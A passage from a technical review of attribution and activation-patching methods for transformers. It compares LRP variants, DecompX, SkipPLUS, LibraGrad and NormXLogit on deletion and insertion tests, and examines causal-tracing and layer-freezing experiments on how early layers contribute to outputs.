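Finding the answer in the passage is not quite the same as explaining the output, but a deletion test gave similar results. The test measured how much the generated text changed when the least important tokens were removed first and when the most important were removed first. The difference between the two was 0.082 for rollout and 0.323 for AttnLRP.

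Lan and colleagues suggest three reasons for rollout's diffuse maps: signals from distant tokens weaken across many layers, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike, and softmax spreads attention more evenly as texts get longer. They did not test which is responsible, or whether the rows of the rollout matrix had converged. Computing the Dobrushin coefficient for Llama would show whether convergence contributes, though under a causal mask the comparison would have to use only late positions, because the first row never changes.

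LRP works better for transformers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP with leave-one-out scores, which are the change in the output when one token is masked. AttnLRP sends half of the relevance at each attention step through the attention weights and half through the values. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. The model was BERT-Base, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and film reviews (IMDB). The deletion gap in the table is the output when the least relevant tokens are removed first minus the output when the most relevant are removed first, so higher is better.

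| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

You et al. conclude that passing relevance back through softmax is a major source of error. The increase from 0.22 to 0.52 on SST supports this, but the results on IMDB hardly differ. Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard for long reviews. On IMDB, both LRP versions have more than twice the deletion gap of leave-one-out, probably because the same opinion appears several times in a review, so masking one word changes little.

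They then switched from AttnLRP's rule to CP-LRP's in only some layers at a time. On SST, switching a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10 of 12, and in early layers AttnLRP's rule was sometimes better. This shows that AttnLRP's maps depend on the later layers, as one would expect from a method that keeps negative contributions. If the maps had converged to a pattern fixed by the early layers, changing the rule at layer 10 could not have changed their correlations.

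AttnLRP has a different problem in that it violates implementation invariance. You et al. illustrate this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. Splitting the relevance of 24 equally at each multiplication gives 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 · 3) · 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 · (3 · 4). Leave-one-out gives 24 for each number either way, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. For two simple attention networks that differed only in this kind of grouping, the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was 0.79, whereas an invariant method would give a correlation of 1. Those networks had no softmax. In a real transformer, softmax sits between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped this way.

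### Sign errors

Methods that never produce negative scores have another weakness besides convergence, because they can't show that a word counted against the output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a test for this. It takes the input part x* with the largest score in absolute terms, removes it, and computes

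ΔC = confidence with x* − confidence without x*.

If the score is positive but ΔC is negative, or the reverse, the explanation has the wrong sign. One of the paper's examples is a restaurant review that praises the service and calls something "horrible garbage". The model labels the review negative. Raw attention gives both phrases positive scores, although the praise counts against that label.

Liu and colleagues report that such errors became more frequent with depth on Yelp reviews and SST for almost all the methods they tested. They varied depth only in convolutional and recurrent networks with an attention layer, so this is limited evidence about transformers. The two transformers they tested answer questions about images. Methods that did well on the simpler networks often made more sign errors on these transformers, but the two groups of models differ in much more than depth. Sign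 errors are also a separate problem from attributions that shrink towards zero in the early layers, which the next section describes for vision transformers.

Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients removed most of the errors. To find out why, Liu and colleagues tried using only the sign of the gradient and only its size:

| Share of explanations with the wrong sign | Yelp | AG News | Questions about images |
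|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

The size of the gradient can't express negative effects, yet it did about as well as the sign alone on two datasets and much better on AG News. It must have helped by ranking a different word first, one that did support the prediction. The improvement from the sign alone therefore doesn't prove, as the paper claims, that a method must be able to express negative effects.

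## Starting an attribution at the first layer or in the middle

An attribution method that works backwards from the output can stop at the hidden states in the middle of the model instead of continuing to the input. It then scores those hidden states and draws each score over the word or image patch at the same position. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) argues that this explains vision transformers better than going back to the first layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Many of these models also have a class token, which collects information from the patches and whose final hidden state is used to make the prediction.

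An attribution map that covers only the second half of the model leaves out how the first half processed the pixels, so its scores may not apply to the image patches they are drawn over.

### DecompX

Mehri and colleagues' main example is DecompX, a method for BERT-like text models. It writes every hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and keeps these vectors separate through the whole model. Each token's final vector gives that token's share of the output score.

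The output of an attention block is easy to split by token. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) shows that if the attention weights and the normalisation scale are fixed at their values from the actual run, the output is exactly a sum of one transformed vector per token, plus a constant.

The MLPs are harder to decompose because their activation functions are not linear. According to *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025), DecompX divides the activation function's output only approximately. Suppose one token contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −4. The total is −1, which GELU, a common activation function, turns into −0.159. DecompX scales both contributions by the same factor, giving 0.476 and −0.635. These add up to −0.159, but without the second token the neuron's output would have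 been about 3, not 0.476.

Mehri and colleagues show DecompX maps of one image, with the attribution started at each layer. Maps that start in the initial layers are noisy, and starting later can improve the results considerably. Mehri and colleagues don't establish the cause of the noise, but accumulated approximation error is plausible, since an attribution that starts at the first layer of the 24-layer EVA Large passes through 24 MLPs, and one that starts in the middle passes through 12.

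### Vanishing attributions

Methods that multiply one matrix per layer, such as attention rollout, can also suffer from what Mehri and colleagues call vanishing attributions. The product of many small numbers is nearly zero, so the final map is almost blank. If the rows of each matrix add up to only 0.5, a 12-layer model leaves 0.5¹², or about 0.02 percent, of the original total.

Rollout normally uses rows that add up to 1, which keeps the total constant. But the patches can still lose their scores to the class token. ALTI, the method that Ferrando and colleagues propose, shows how. To find how much token j contributes to an output vector y, it takes that token's transformed vector T(j) and computes

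contribution = max(0, |y| − |y − T(j)|),

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute values. It then rescales the contributions to add up to 1. Let y = (2, 2) be the sum of (2, 1) from the class token, (0.5, 0.5) from patch A and (−0.5, 0.5) from patch B. The contributions are 3, 1 and 0, so the class token gets 75 percent, patch A gets 25 percent and patch B gets nothing. If every patch fares like patch B in every layer, the class token keeps all the relevance and the image map is blank.

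On ViT Base, a 12-layer vision transformer, ALTI's maps were almost entirely zero and did worse than random scores, which Mehri and colleagues blame on ALTI's clipping at zero. ALTI was competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc, which doesn't clip, showed the reverse pattern. GenAtt, another rollout method, had no such problem on any model they tested.

ALTI also worked well on text. Ferrando and colleagues measured how much BERT's predicted probability dropped after they removed the highest-ranked words. For sentiment in IMDB film reviews, the drop was 0.308 with ALTI, 0.214 with the better of two versions of integrated gradients, and 0.09 with attention rollout. Multiplying matrices from the first layer onwards can therefore produce useful maps, depending on the model and the method.

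### PLUS and SkipPLUS

Mehri and colleagues' remedy is to start the same method at several layers and add the maps. Let f(l) be the part of the model from layer l to the output, x(l) the hidden states that enter it, and A(f(l), x(l)) the map that method A produces for that part. In a model with L layers, numbered from 0,

PLUS = A(f(0), x(0)) + A(f(1), x(1)) + … + A(f(L−1), x(L−1)).

SkipPLUS uses the same sum but starts at layer m, which is half of L, rounded up. In a 24-layer model, it adds the maps that start at layers 12 to 23.

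Here is an invented case with four layers and two patches:

| Map | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Started at layer 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Started at layer 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Started at layer 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Started at layer 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PLUS | 7 | 5 |
| SkipPLUS | 4 | 2 |

The ordinary map, which starts at layer 0, ranks patch 2 first. PLUS and SkipPLUS both rank patch 1 first, because the later maps agree and the two early ones mostly cancel out.

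To choose the cut-off, Mehri and colleagues dropped layers from the start of the sum one at a time. Starting at the first layer or the middle layer worked best. If the early maps were only noise, we would expect results to improve more steadily as those maps were removed. The good result for the full sum suggests that much of the noise cancels or is small next to the later maps. Mehri and colleagues chose the middle layer after comparing cut-offs, so part of its advantage may be specific to the models they tested.

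The two techniques work with any attribution method. Applying gradient times input from every layer and summing the results gives an existing method called CAT. LayerCAM, which comes from convolutional networks, also adds maps from different layers but first rescales them so that early layers count about as much as late ones. Mehri and colleagues advise against this rescaling for vision transformers because it would amplify the noisy maps.

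### Deletion against insertion

Mehri and colleagues tested three classifiers. EVA Large and one ViT Base model sorted 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and a second ViT Base model classified 2,000 bone X-rays from the MURA dataset as normal or abnormal. They ran deletion and insertion tests and recorded the accuracy and the probability of the correct label. For ImageNet, they also checked whether the highest-scoring patches fell inside a hand-labelled outline of the object. This segmentation test measures how well a map matches human labelling, so it assesses plausibility more than faithfulness.

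They removed patches by leaving their tokens out, not by painting them black, since painting a dark patch black changes very little.

DecompX with SkipPLUS clearly beat every other method, including DecompX without SkipPLUS, on nearly all the measures. The exception was insertion on EVA Large, where it came close to the best method, AttCAT. AttCAT multiplies gradient times input by attention weights and sums the maps over all layers, so it is a case of PLUS. Even plain gradient times input was among the better methods when combined with SkipPLUS.

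Ranking patches at random did surprisingly well on insertion and badly on deletion. Vision transformers can recognise an object from a scattered sample of patches, so adding patches at random soon restores the right label, and deleting them at random takes a long time to remove it. A good insertion score is therefore weak evidence for an attribution method unless it clearly exceeds the score from random ranking.

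Methods that did better on deletion also tended to do worse on insertion, and the same trade-off appeared when Mehri and colleagues varied the starting layer. Redundant evidence can cause this even if the attribution is sensible. Imagine a model that recognises a cat whenever it sees both eyes or both ears, with one patch for each:

| Order of the patches | Deletions until the cat is lost | Insertions until the cat is found |
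|---|---|---|
| Left eye, right eye, left ear, right ear | 3 | 2 |
| Left eye, left ear, right eye, right ear | 2 | 3 |

No order needs only two steps in both tests, because deletion has to break every sufficient pair while insertion has to complete just one. A method can therefore do better on one test and worse on the other without becoming more or less faithful overall. DecompX with SkipPLUS was close to the best on both, so the trade-off was not severe for these images.

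Segmentation scores rose and fell with deletion scores, but covering the whole object improves both, so their agreement adds limited evidence. Mehri and colleagues also looked at a few photographs that contain both a zebra and an elephant, where a map has to change with the label being explained. They describe this as a preliminary, qualitative check.

### Choosing the layers by their faithfulness

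The theory does not require the cut-off to be halfway. *FocusViT* (2026) weights attention maps by the gradients of the chosen class and chooses which layers to include based on faithfulness results in validation. It reports better faithfulness and sparsity than existing methods, and competitive robustness and class sensitivity.

Selecting layers this way could adapt to models where the useful maps start early, which a fixed rule can't do. But the selected layers will also tend to suit the test used to select them. In the cat example, selecting by deletion would favour the second order, while selecting by insertion would favour the first. A fair comparison needs new images and, preferably, a different kind of intervention.

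### How much the later maps add

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) offers another explanation for poor gradient maps, which is that multiplication and division distort gradient times input in transformers. If a layer computes x · x and x is 3, the output is 9, but gradient times input gives 6 × 3 = 18. Normalisation instead makes the score too low. Doubling a hidden state leaves its normalised version practically unchanged, so the gradient along that direction is close to zero, and gradient times input gives the hidden state a total score of about zero.

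LibraGrad corrects these errors in the backward pass. It holds the normalisation scale constant and halves the gradient where two branches of an MLP are multiplied, two changes that resemble GIM's. It also holds the attention weights constant. The table gives deletion scores for ViT-B, where higher is better. The average covers 1,000 images from each of four datasets. FullGrad+ adds gradient times input from every layer, plus terms for the model's biases.

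| Method | Maps start at | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 26.5 | 26.9 |
| Integrated gradients | Input | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| DecompX | Input | 37.8 | 37.4 |
| Gradient times input | Input | 34.4 | 37.0 |
| Gradient times input, corrected | Input | 38.6 | 38.1 |
| FullGrad+ | Every layer | 44.2 | 48.1 |
| FullGrad+, corrected | Every layer | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| AttCAT, corrected | Every layer | 63.5 | 61.8 |

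Correcting the gradient barely helped the maps that start only at the input, and on the X-rays it lowered their score from 25.5 to 21.6. Gradient times input with the corrected gradient scored within about one point of DecompX on all four datasets, probably because the two methods hold nearly the same quantities constant.

Adding maps from later layers raised the average from 38.1 to 62.8. Some of that gain could come from the bias terms in FullGrad+, but AttCAT did almost as well without them. These results strongly support using later layers in vision transformers. They don't support skipping the early layers, since FullGrad+ and AttCAT both include them.

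### What a score in the middle of the model belongs to

By layer 12, context mixing has added information from other patches to the hidden state at each patch's position. An attribution map that starts at layer 12 scores these mixed states. Drawing the scores on the image assumes that each state still represents the patch at its position.

Suppose two patches have the values x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and the first half of the model computes

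h1 = 4·x1 + 6·x2 and h2 = x2.

The second half of the model outputs h1 and does not use h2, so an attribution map of the hidden states assigns 10 to the first position and 0 to the second. Placed over the image, this map attributes the whole output to patch 1. But the output is 4·x1 + 6·x2, so removing patch 2 lowers it by 6, while removing patch 1 lowers it by only 4.

Brunner and colleagues studied this problem in text models in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. According to Ferrando and colleagues' summary, attention mixed the input information heavily, but a learned linear map could still recover the original token from hidden states with high accuracy. They cite later work that attributes part of this to the residual connection, which preserves a position's own content and outweighs what attention adds.

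But high identifiability doesn't justify transferring the whole score to one token, because a classifier needs only a trace that distinguishes the token from the others in the sentence. In the example, h1 could contain such a trace of patch 1 even though most of its value comes from patch 2. To justify the transfer, we need to know how much each patch contributed to the part of h1 that later layers use.

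The assumption can also hold well enough for some purposes. Neighbouring patches often show the same object, so moving credit between them may hardly change which region of the image stands out. Mehri and colleagues deleted patches at the input and still found an advantage for SkipPLUS, so its ranking must be informative about the input, not just about the hidden states.

Leaving out a token removes its position as well as its pixels. If a model uses the position of a blank patch of sky to store information about the whole image, an attribution map from layer 12 may rank that patch highly, and deleting the patch may lower the prediction, even though the sky itself is irrelevant. Swapping in a different patch of blank sky would keep the position and help separate the effect of losing it from the effect of losing the pixels.

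### The case for exact attribution at any layer

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) reject the idea that shallow layers explain less. They split a model at any layer into a first part, which turns the input x into features A, and a second part, which turns A into the output y. They run a baseline input, usually an all-black image, through both parts to get baseline features A′ and baseline output y′. They then use integrated gradients along the line from A′ to A to divide y − y′ among the features.

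In theory, completeness makes these scores add up to exactly y − y′ at every layer. Cui and Fan therefore judge an attribution by its error, the difference between the actual sum and y − y′. If the error is small, they consider the explanation valid even when the map looks poor. They say a shallow map looks less like the object because the model has not finished extracting its features by that layer.

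Their emphasis on the baseline exposes a weakness in PLUS. Gradient times input at a hidden layer implicitly compares the hidden states with all-zero ones, and there may be no real image that produces those. PLUS also adds up maps from different layers, each with a different baseline.

In practice, the attributions are not exact, and the errors are larger in early layers. Cui and Fan tested DETR, an object detector that passes an image through a convolutional network, ResNet, and then a transformer. For class probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, the error was 0.27 at the ResNet features and 0.03 at the output of the transformer's encoder. They explain that early features go through more nonlinear computation before the output, so the integral needs more steps. In VGG, an older convolutional network, the error fell from 0.18 at the first stage to 0.08 at the fourth, but rose to 0.13 at the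 last.

### Why adding up is not enough

In the example with two patches, attribution to the inputs gives 4 and 6, and attribution to the hidden states gives 10 and 0. The second is correct about h1 and h2 but wrong about the patches. We can't detect this mistake from the error, which is zero for both attributions.

Completeness also gives no basis for choosing between starting layers. In the invented PLUS case, the four maps rank the patches differently, but each map adds up to 3, and so does their average.

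The ViT-B results support the same conclusion. Integrated gradients, which is complete apart from numerical error, had an average deletion score of 36.6. Corrected FullGrad+ scored 62.8, even though its total generally exceeds the output because it adds an input map for every layer.

Cui and Fan would not accept this comparison because they object to deletion tests. Their example is a couple who have a child. There would be no child without the father, so a deletion test gives him all the credit, but it also gives the mother all the credit for the same reason, which is clearly wrong. If the example is written as x1 · x2 with both inputs equal to 1, removing either input lowers the output by 1, while integrated gradients gives each input one half.

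This is a good reason not to treat the drop after one removal as a share of the output. But a deletion test uses only the order of the scores, and here a tie would count as correct. Cui and Fan also object that removing parts of an image destroys the relationships between them and creates artefacts. That concern applies to all such tests, but the strong random baseline on insertion suggests that vision transformers still work fairly well when patches are missing.

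Cui and Fan concede that intermediate features do not contain everything the model extracts from an image. They say deep features are necessary to show the full basis for a prediction, and they criticise a method called ODAM because it explains DETR with ResNet features. They show that a noisy shallow map can correctly describe how the output depends on shallow features, but not that the map is a good guide to which parts of the image matter.

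### The length of a word's embedding

For text, Abbasi and colleagues found a useful signal in the embedding layer itself. Rare words tend to have longer embedding vectors, and the length alone can rank the words of a sentence by importance. NormXLogit multiplies this length by a readout from the last layer:

score of token i = |embedding of token i| × (predicted class's score when the output step reads token i's last hidden state).

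The second factor on its own is called LogAt. A classifier normally applies the output step only to a special token, such as BERT's class token. LogAt applies it to every token to find which ones point to the same answer.

Abbasi and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, DeBERTa and BERT. These are the average drops in confidence after removing the highest-ranked words, for sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and question answering (QNLI). A larger drop is better. DecompX works only on BERT-like models.

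| Method | LLaMA 2, SST-2 | LLaMA 2, MNLI | LLaMA 2, QNLI | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | BERT, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.448 | 0.336 | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.364 |
| Embedding length | 0.299 | 0.420 | 0.272 | 0.311 | 0.393 | 0.304 |
| LogAt | 0.341 | 0.518 | 0.378 | 0.364 | 0.566 | 0.394 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.519 | 0.363 | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.402 |
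| DecompX | – | – | – | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.460 |

The embedding length beat random scores in every BERT test, but in LLaMA 2 it did so only for sentiment. Most of NormXLogit's performance comes from the last layer. Over the nine combinations of model and classification task, LogAt, its last-layer score, beat random scores by 0.118 on average, and multiplying it by the embedding length added another 0.012. In LLaMA 2, the length added essentially nothing and made results on QNLI slightly worse.

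Ranking by length did better on STS-B, where a model rates how similar two sentences are. Removing important words should lower the correlation between the model's ratings and the correct ones. In DeBERTa, the correlation fell to 0.199 with ranking by length, 0.214 with gradient times input, and 0.430 with random removal. Abbasi and colleagues think this is because the sentences in a pair often begin alike and differ in rarer words near the end.

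The length of a word's embedding is the same in every sentence and for every label. It can suggest which words are likely to matter, but it can't explain why a model classified one review as positive and another as negative. Abbasi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another, as "government" requires "itself" in "This government alarms itself". When they scored words by embedding length, the decisive word received a score of 0.14. They consider this high, but if the scores add up to 1, scoring every token equally in a seven-token sentence would also give it about 0.14.

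NormXLogit also did worse than gradient methods on the sufficiency test, which keeps only the highest-ranked words. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that it finds words that matter in context but are not enough to support the prediction on their own. This resembles the trade-off between deletion and insertion in images. NormXLogit's second factor also relies on a stronger assumption than SkipPLUS does, namely that a token's last hidden state still belongs to that token after every layer has mixed in context.

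DecompX scored best on all three BERT tasks, even though it starts at the first layer. BERT-Base and ViT Base both have 12 layers, so the number of layers alone can't explain the noise in DecompX's image maps. The noise may have more to do with images, where many small patches carry overlapping evidence, or with how the two kinds of model process their tokens. Mehri and colleagues left applying SkipPLUS to text for future work, so their results are no reason to skip the early layers of a language model.

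## Changing inputs and hidden states at different depths

Deleting image patches, as Mehri and colleagues did, changes the input to the first layer. Researchers can also change a hidden state partway through the model instead of the input. Repeating this at every layer shows how deep in the model a change can still alter the output. These experiments are the strongest causal evidence that early layers affect the output, although a layer can affect it without explaining it.

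### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden state at one layer, recomputes all later layers, and measures the output. Lincroft and colleagues explain that it takes three runs. For example, the first run might use the question "What is the capital of France?" and save the hidden states. The second uses "What is the capital of Italy?" and outputs "Rome". The third repeats the question about Italy but, at one layer, replaces the state at "Italy" with the saved state for "France". If the answer becomes "Paris", replacing that one state was enough to change the answer.

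Some results are certain in advance. Replacing the embedding of "Italy" with that of "France" is the same as typing the other question, so the answer has to change. Replacing the hidden states at every position in any layer makes the rest of the run identical to the run that supplied them. The test is therefore informative only when some positions keep their own states, and the interesting result is the depth at which the swap stops changing the answer.

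Patching one layer at a time does not always identify a depth that matters more than the others. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching single layers had almost no effect at any depth in LLaMA-2 13B and restored roughly the full effect at every depth in StableLM-2 1.6B.

### Random vectors in place of earlier words

A language model predicts the next token from the state at the last position, which gets information from other positions only through attention. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested how late in the model the states at those other positions still matter. At some layer k, they replaced the states at every position except the last with random vectors of the same length, then ran the later layers. In a milder version, which they call freezing, the later layers attended to the earlier tokens' layer-k states instead of updated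 ones.

They tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, on three text tasks. For arithmetic they used Llemma-7B, a model trained for maths. The table shows how far up each change had to start before the model did about as well as normal:

| Task | Freezing | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of 194 countries | About layer 15 | Layers 20 to 25 |
| Sums with two or three single-digit numbers | Layer 16 | Last tenth of the layers |
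| SQuAD, 1,000 questions about a paragraph | Layer 20 in Llama2, 25 in Yi, 30 in Mistral | Layers 25 to 27 in Llama2, never fully in Yi or Mistral |
| Summaries of 100 news articles | About layer 20 in Llama2, top layers in Yi, never fully in Mistral | Top layers in Yi, clear loss in Llama2 and Mistral |

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that changes in the last 30 to 50 percent of the layers often do little harm. The 50 percent figure comes from freezing. Random vectors were harmless in the last 30 percent of the layers for capitals, but only in the last 10 percent for arithmetic.

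Changes in earlier layers could reduce performance to chance. On capitals, performance began to recover anywhere from layer 8, for freezing in Llama2, to layer 25, for one kind of random vector in Yi.

Replacing a word's hidden state at layer 5 with a random vector destroys the word itself as well as anything the first five layers have added to it. Performance would fall to chance even if those layers had only passed the words along, so the drop doesn't show that the early layers compute something essential.

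Freezing is better evidence because it leaves the words in place. With the earlier tokens frozen at layer 8, Llama2 was still close to chance on questions about capitals, so the first quarter of the layers had not processed the question enough for the rest of the model to answer it. Some of the lost accuracy could also arise because later layers were never trained to use layer-8 states.

### Italy, France and newer models

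Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also ran the swap of "Italy" and "France", using pairs of countries whose names have the same number of tokens. All three models had a clear transition near the start of the last third of the layers. Swapping before that point changed the answer to match the new country, but swapping later left it as "Rome", presumably because the last position had already received the relevant information from the country's name.

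Newer models behave much the same way. *MicroLens* (2026) reports the equivalent test on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. Copying the hidden state for "Japan" over the one for "Russia" changed the answer to "Tokyo" when done at any layer up to 21, but the answer stayed "Moscow" from layer 22 onward.

*MicroLens* also tried a narrower swap that changes only the part of the state that the Jacobian lens associates with a word. In a prompt asking for the opposite of "undue", replacing "undue" with "rural" in this way produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens read both words as formatting tokens and the swap failed. The copying test shows that the whole state at layer 12 contains enough to change an answer, but the lens can't isolate the relevant part.

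Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions in a text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely affected the later positions, except for a few layers at the very top.

In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit when they passed hidden states between two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One copy read a text, and the other had to answer a question about it using the first copy's states. This worked when the states came from early layers and went into early layers. Performance dropped sharply when they went into later layers, where the second copy could no longer make good use of new information from other positions.

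The limit can also be lower. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped states between two versions of the Apertus model, before and after fine-tuning on example answers. In one test, the two versions' scores differed by 0.47. Replacing the base version's states for a text with the fine-tuned version's accounted for 22 to 46 percent of that difference at layers 2 to 12. From layer 14 of 32 onward, replacing them had no effect.

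A patched model can behave unlike either of the models it combines, so its results need careful interpretation. In the same experiment, when the researchers replaced the states after the text at layer 12, the base version's score fell from 0.43 to −0.48, far below the fine-tuned version's −0.04.

### Memorised phrases and facts in GPT2-XL

The depth of the transfer also depends on the task in the prompt. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, shows this by adding random noise to the embedding of an important word, which spoils the prediction, and then restoring one hidden state at a time to its value from the clean run. If restoring a state brings back the right answer, that state must contain information the noise removed.

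For a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, GPT2-XL gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.93. Adding noise to "Eiffel" lowers this to about 0.1. Restoring the original hidden state at the last token of "Eiffel" raises the probability most around layers 10 to 20, while restoring the state at the prompt's last position helps from about layer 30. Attention must have carried the information from the first position to the second between these layers.

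Traces of about 40 prompts place this transfer at quite different depths in the model's 48 layers:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Transfer to the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised string | ".co." followed by "uk" | Layers 7 to 13 |
| Memorised English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free" followed by "encyclopedia" | Layers 15 to 22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" followed by "Cardiff" | Layers 25 to 35 |

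The information reaches the last position within the first third of the model for ".co.uk", but only after the halfway point for Cardiff. One explanation is that, for a fact, the model must build a richer representation of "Wales" before the last position can use it. But the memorised prompts were also easier for the model, so the traces don't show whether the difference comes from difficulty or from the kind of knowledge. Strong noise also produces embeddings that the model never saw in training.

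Models can join the pieces of a word even earlier. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied words that Llama2-7B splits into two tokens. Patching the attention output in layer 1 closed 53 percent of the gap at the second token, more than patching any other single component, and patching anything before that had no effect. Ordinary pairs of separate words did not show this, so early attention seems to have a specific role in joining word pieces.

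### Arithmetic without early mixing

Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence that early layers can be necessary without containing any information about the answer. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) examined when the numbers in sums such as A + B + C have to interact in Llama-3-8B, which gets 99.4 percent of these sums right without writing out any steps.

The method replaces each hidden state with its average over many prompts that have the same token in the same position. In 42 + 20 + 15, it replaces the state at "20" with the average over sums that have 20 in the middle but different numbers around it. This average still represents 20 and that the prompt is an addition, but nothing about 42 or 15.

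The researchers could do this at the end of the first 15 layers with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy collapsed with one more layer. After those 15 layers, the last position needed access to the other numbers in only two layers, 15 and 16 (counted from 0), and could then finish the sum by itself. This reduced model correctly answered 99.5 percent of the sums that the full model got right.

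After 15 of 32 layers, then, a token's hidden state doesn't have to contain anything specific to the sum except that token's own number. A state for 20 that is the same in 42 + 20 + 15 and 7 + 20 + 91 can't contain the answer to either. The model still needs the early layers, though. It failed when the researchers copied the embeddings past more than a few of them, or let each token attend only to itself for more than a few layers. The researchers think these changes produce states that later layers can't process, and that early layers also do general work such as turning a number token into a usable quantity.

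The researchers chose the 15 layers and the two layers using sums of three numbers. The same reduced model kept only 71 percent of the correct answers for multiplication and 31 percent for A − B + C.

*All for One* may also explain part of the damage in the random-vector experiments. Language models often attend heavily to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking this attention severely hurt performance, so they always kept it. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced every earlier position, including the first. That could be why random vectors hurt Llemma's arithmetic when inserted before the last few layers, while Llama-3-8B needed to read the numbers in only two layers. The models also differ, so repeating the random-vector test with the first token left intact would help show whether that token accounts for the gap.

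### Breaking an answer and restoring it

Patching in opposite directions tests different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates this with an invented circuit for "Nobel Peace". A head in layer 0 carries "Nobel" to a neuron in layer 1, which combines it with "Peace". If we start from a run where the model predicts correctly, corrupting any one of the head, the neuron or the word embeddings makes the prediction fail, so all of them are necessary.

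If we instead start from a corrupted run and restore one part at a time, only the neuron restores the prediction. Its value comes from a run in which the head and the embeddings worked normally, so it already includes their effects. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring the prediction back, because "Peace" is still missing. The second test would therefore miss an early component that the first test shows to be essential.

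Restoring a component and cutting it out can also give conflicting results in real models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to 100 facts per model. In GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLPs at the subject's last token helped most, and cutting these MLPs out removed much of the benefit. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention helped most, but cutting it out had little effect.

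Choe and colleagues conclude that their cut did not fully suppress the attention parts. When they set five neighbouring layers to zero at a time, early attention did matter in these models. Another possibility is that other components can supply the same information, as in self-repair. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that a change in the output shows that a component is one way of controlling the behaviour, but not that it is the only way or that the behaviour would disappear without it.

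Even a component that passes both tests may explain little by itself. In a language model that reads from left to right, the state at "Italy" is the same at every layer for the prompts "Italy's capital is" and "Italy's currency is", because the words that differ come later. Replacing that state with a random vector at an early layer would presumably spoil both answers. The state is therefore necessary for both "Rome" and "the euro", but it doesn't determine which one the model gives. An explanation of "Rome" also has to include the later step that combines the country with "capital".

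The early layers are also not the only ones necessary for the output. Csordás and colleagues found that the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B hardly affect later positions but are about as important as the early layers for the prediction at the current position. If a layer counted as an explanation whenever removing it changed the output, nearly every layer would qualify.

### Following a removed sentence through the layers

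The experiments so far change a hidden state and look at the output. Chlenski and colleagues changed the input and looked at every layer in between. They used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages, removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, and measured the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false". Since the score is the product of the normalised last state and the output direction v, the change is

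change in score = Δz · v = |Δz| × |v| × cos(Δz, v),

where Δz is the difference that the removal makes to the state. Even a very large difference leaves the score alone if it is at right angles to v, because the cosine is then zero.

Suppose the state has two entries and the score is the first one, so v = (1, 0), and ignore normalisation. Removing a sentence changes an early state by (0, 3). The product of this change with v is zero, so an early readout doesn't change. If a later layer adds twice the second entry to the first, the final change is (6, 3) and the score rises by 6. If later layers don't use the second entry, the final change is still (0, 3) and the score stays the same. The early change is identical in both cases, so we can't tell from its size whether removing the sentence affected the final score.

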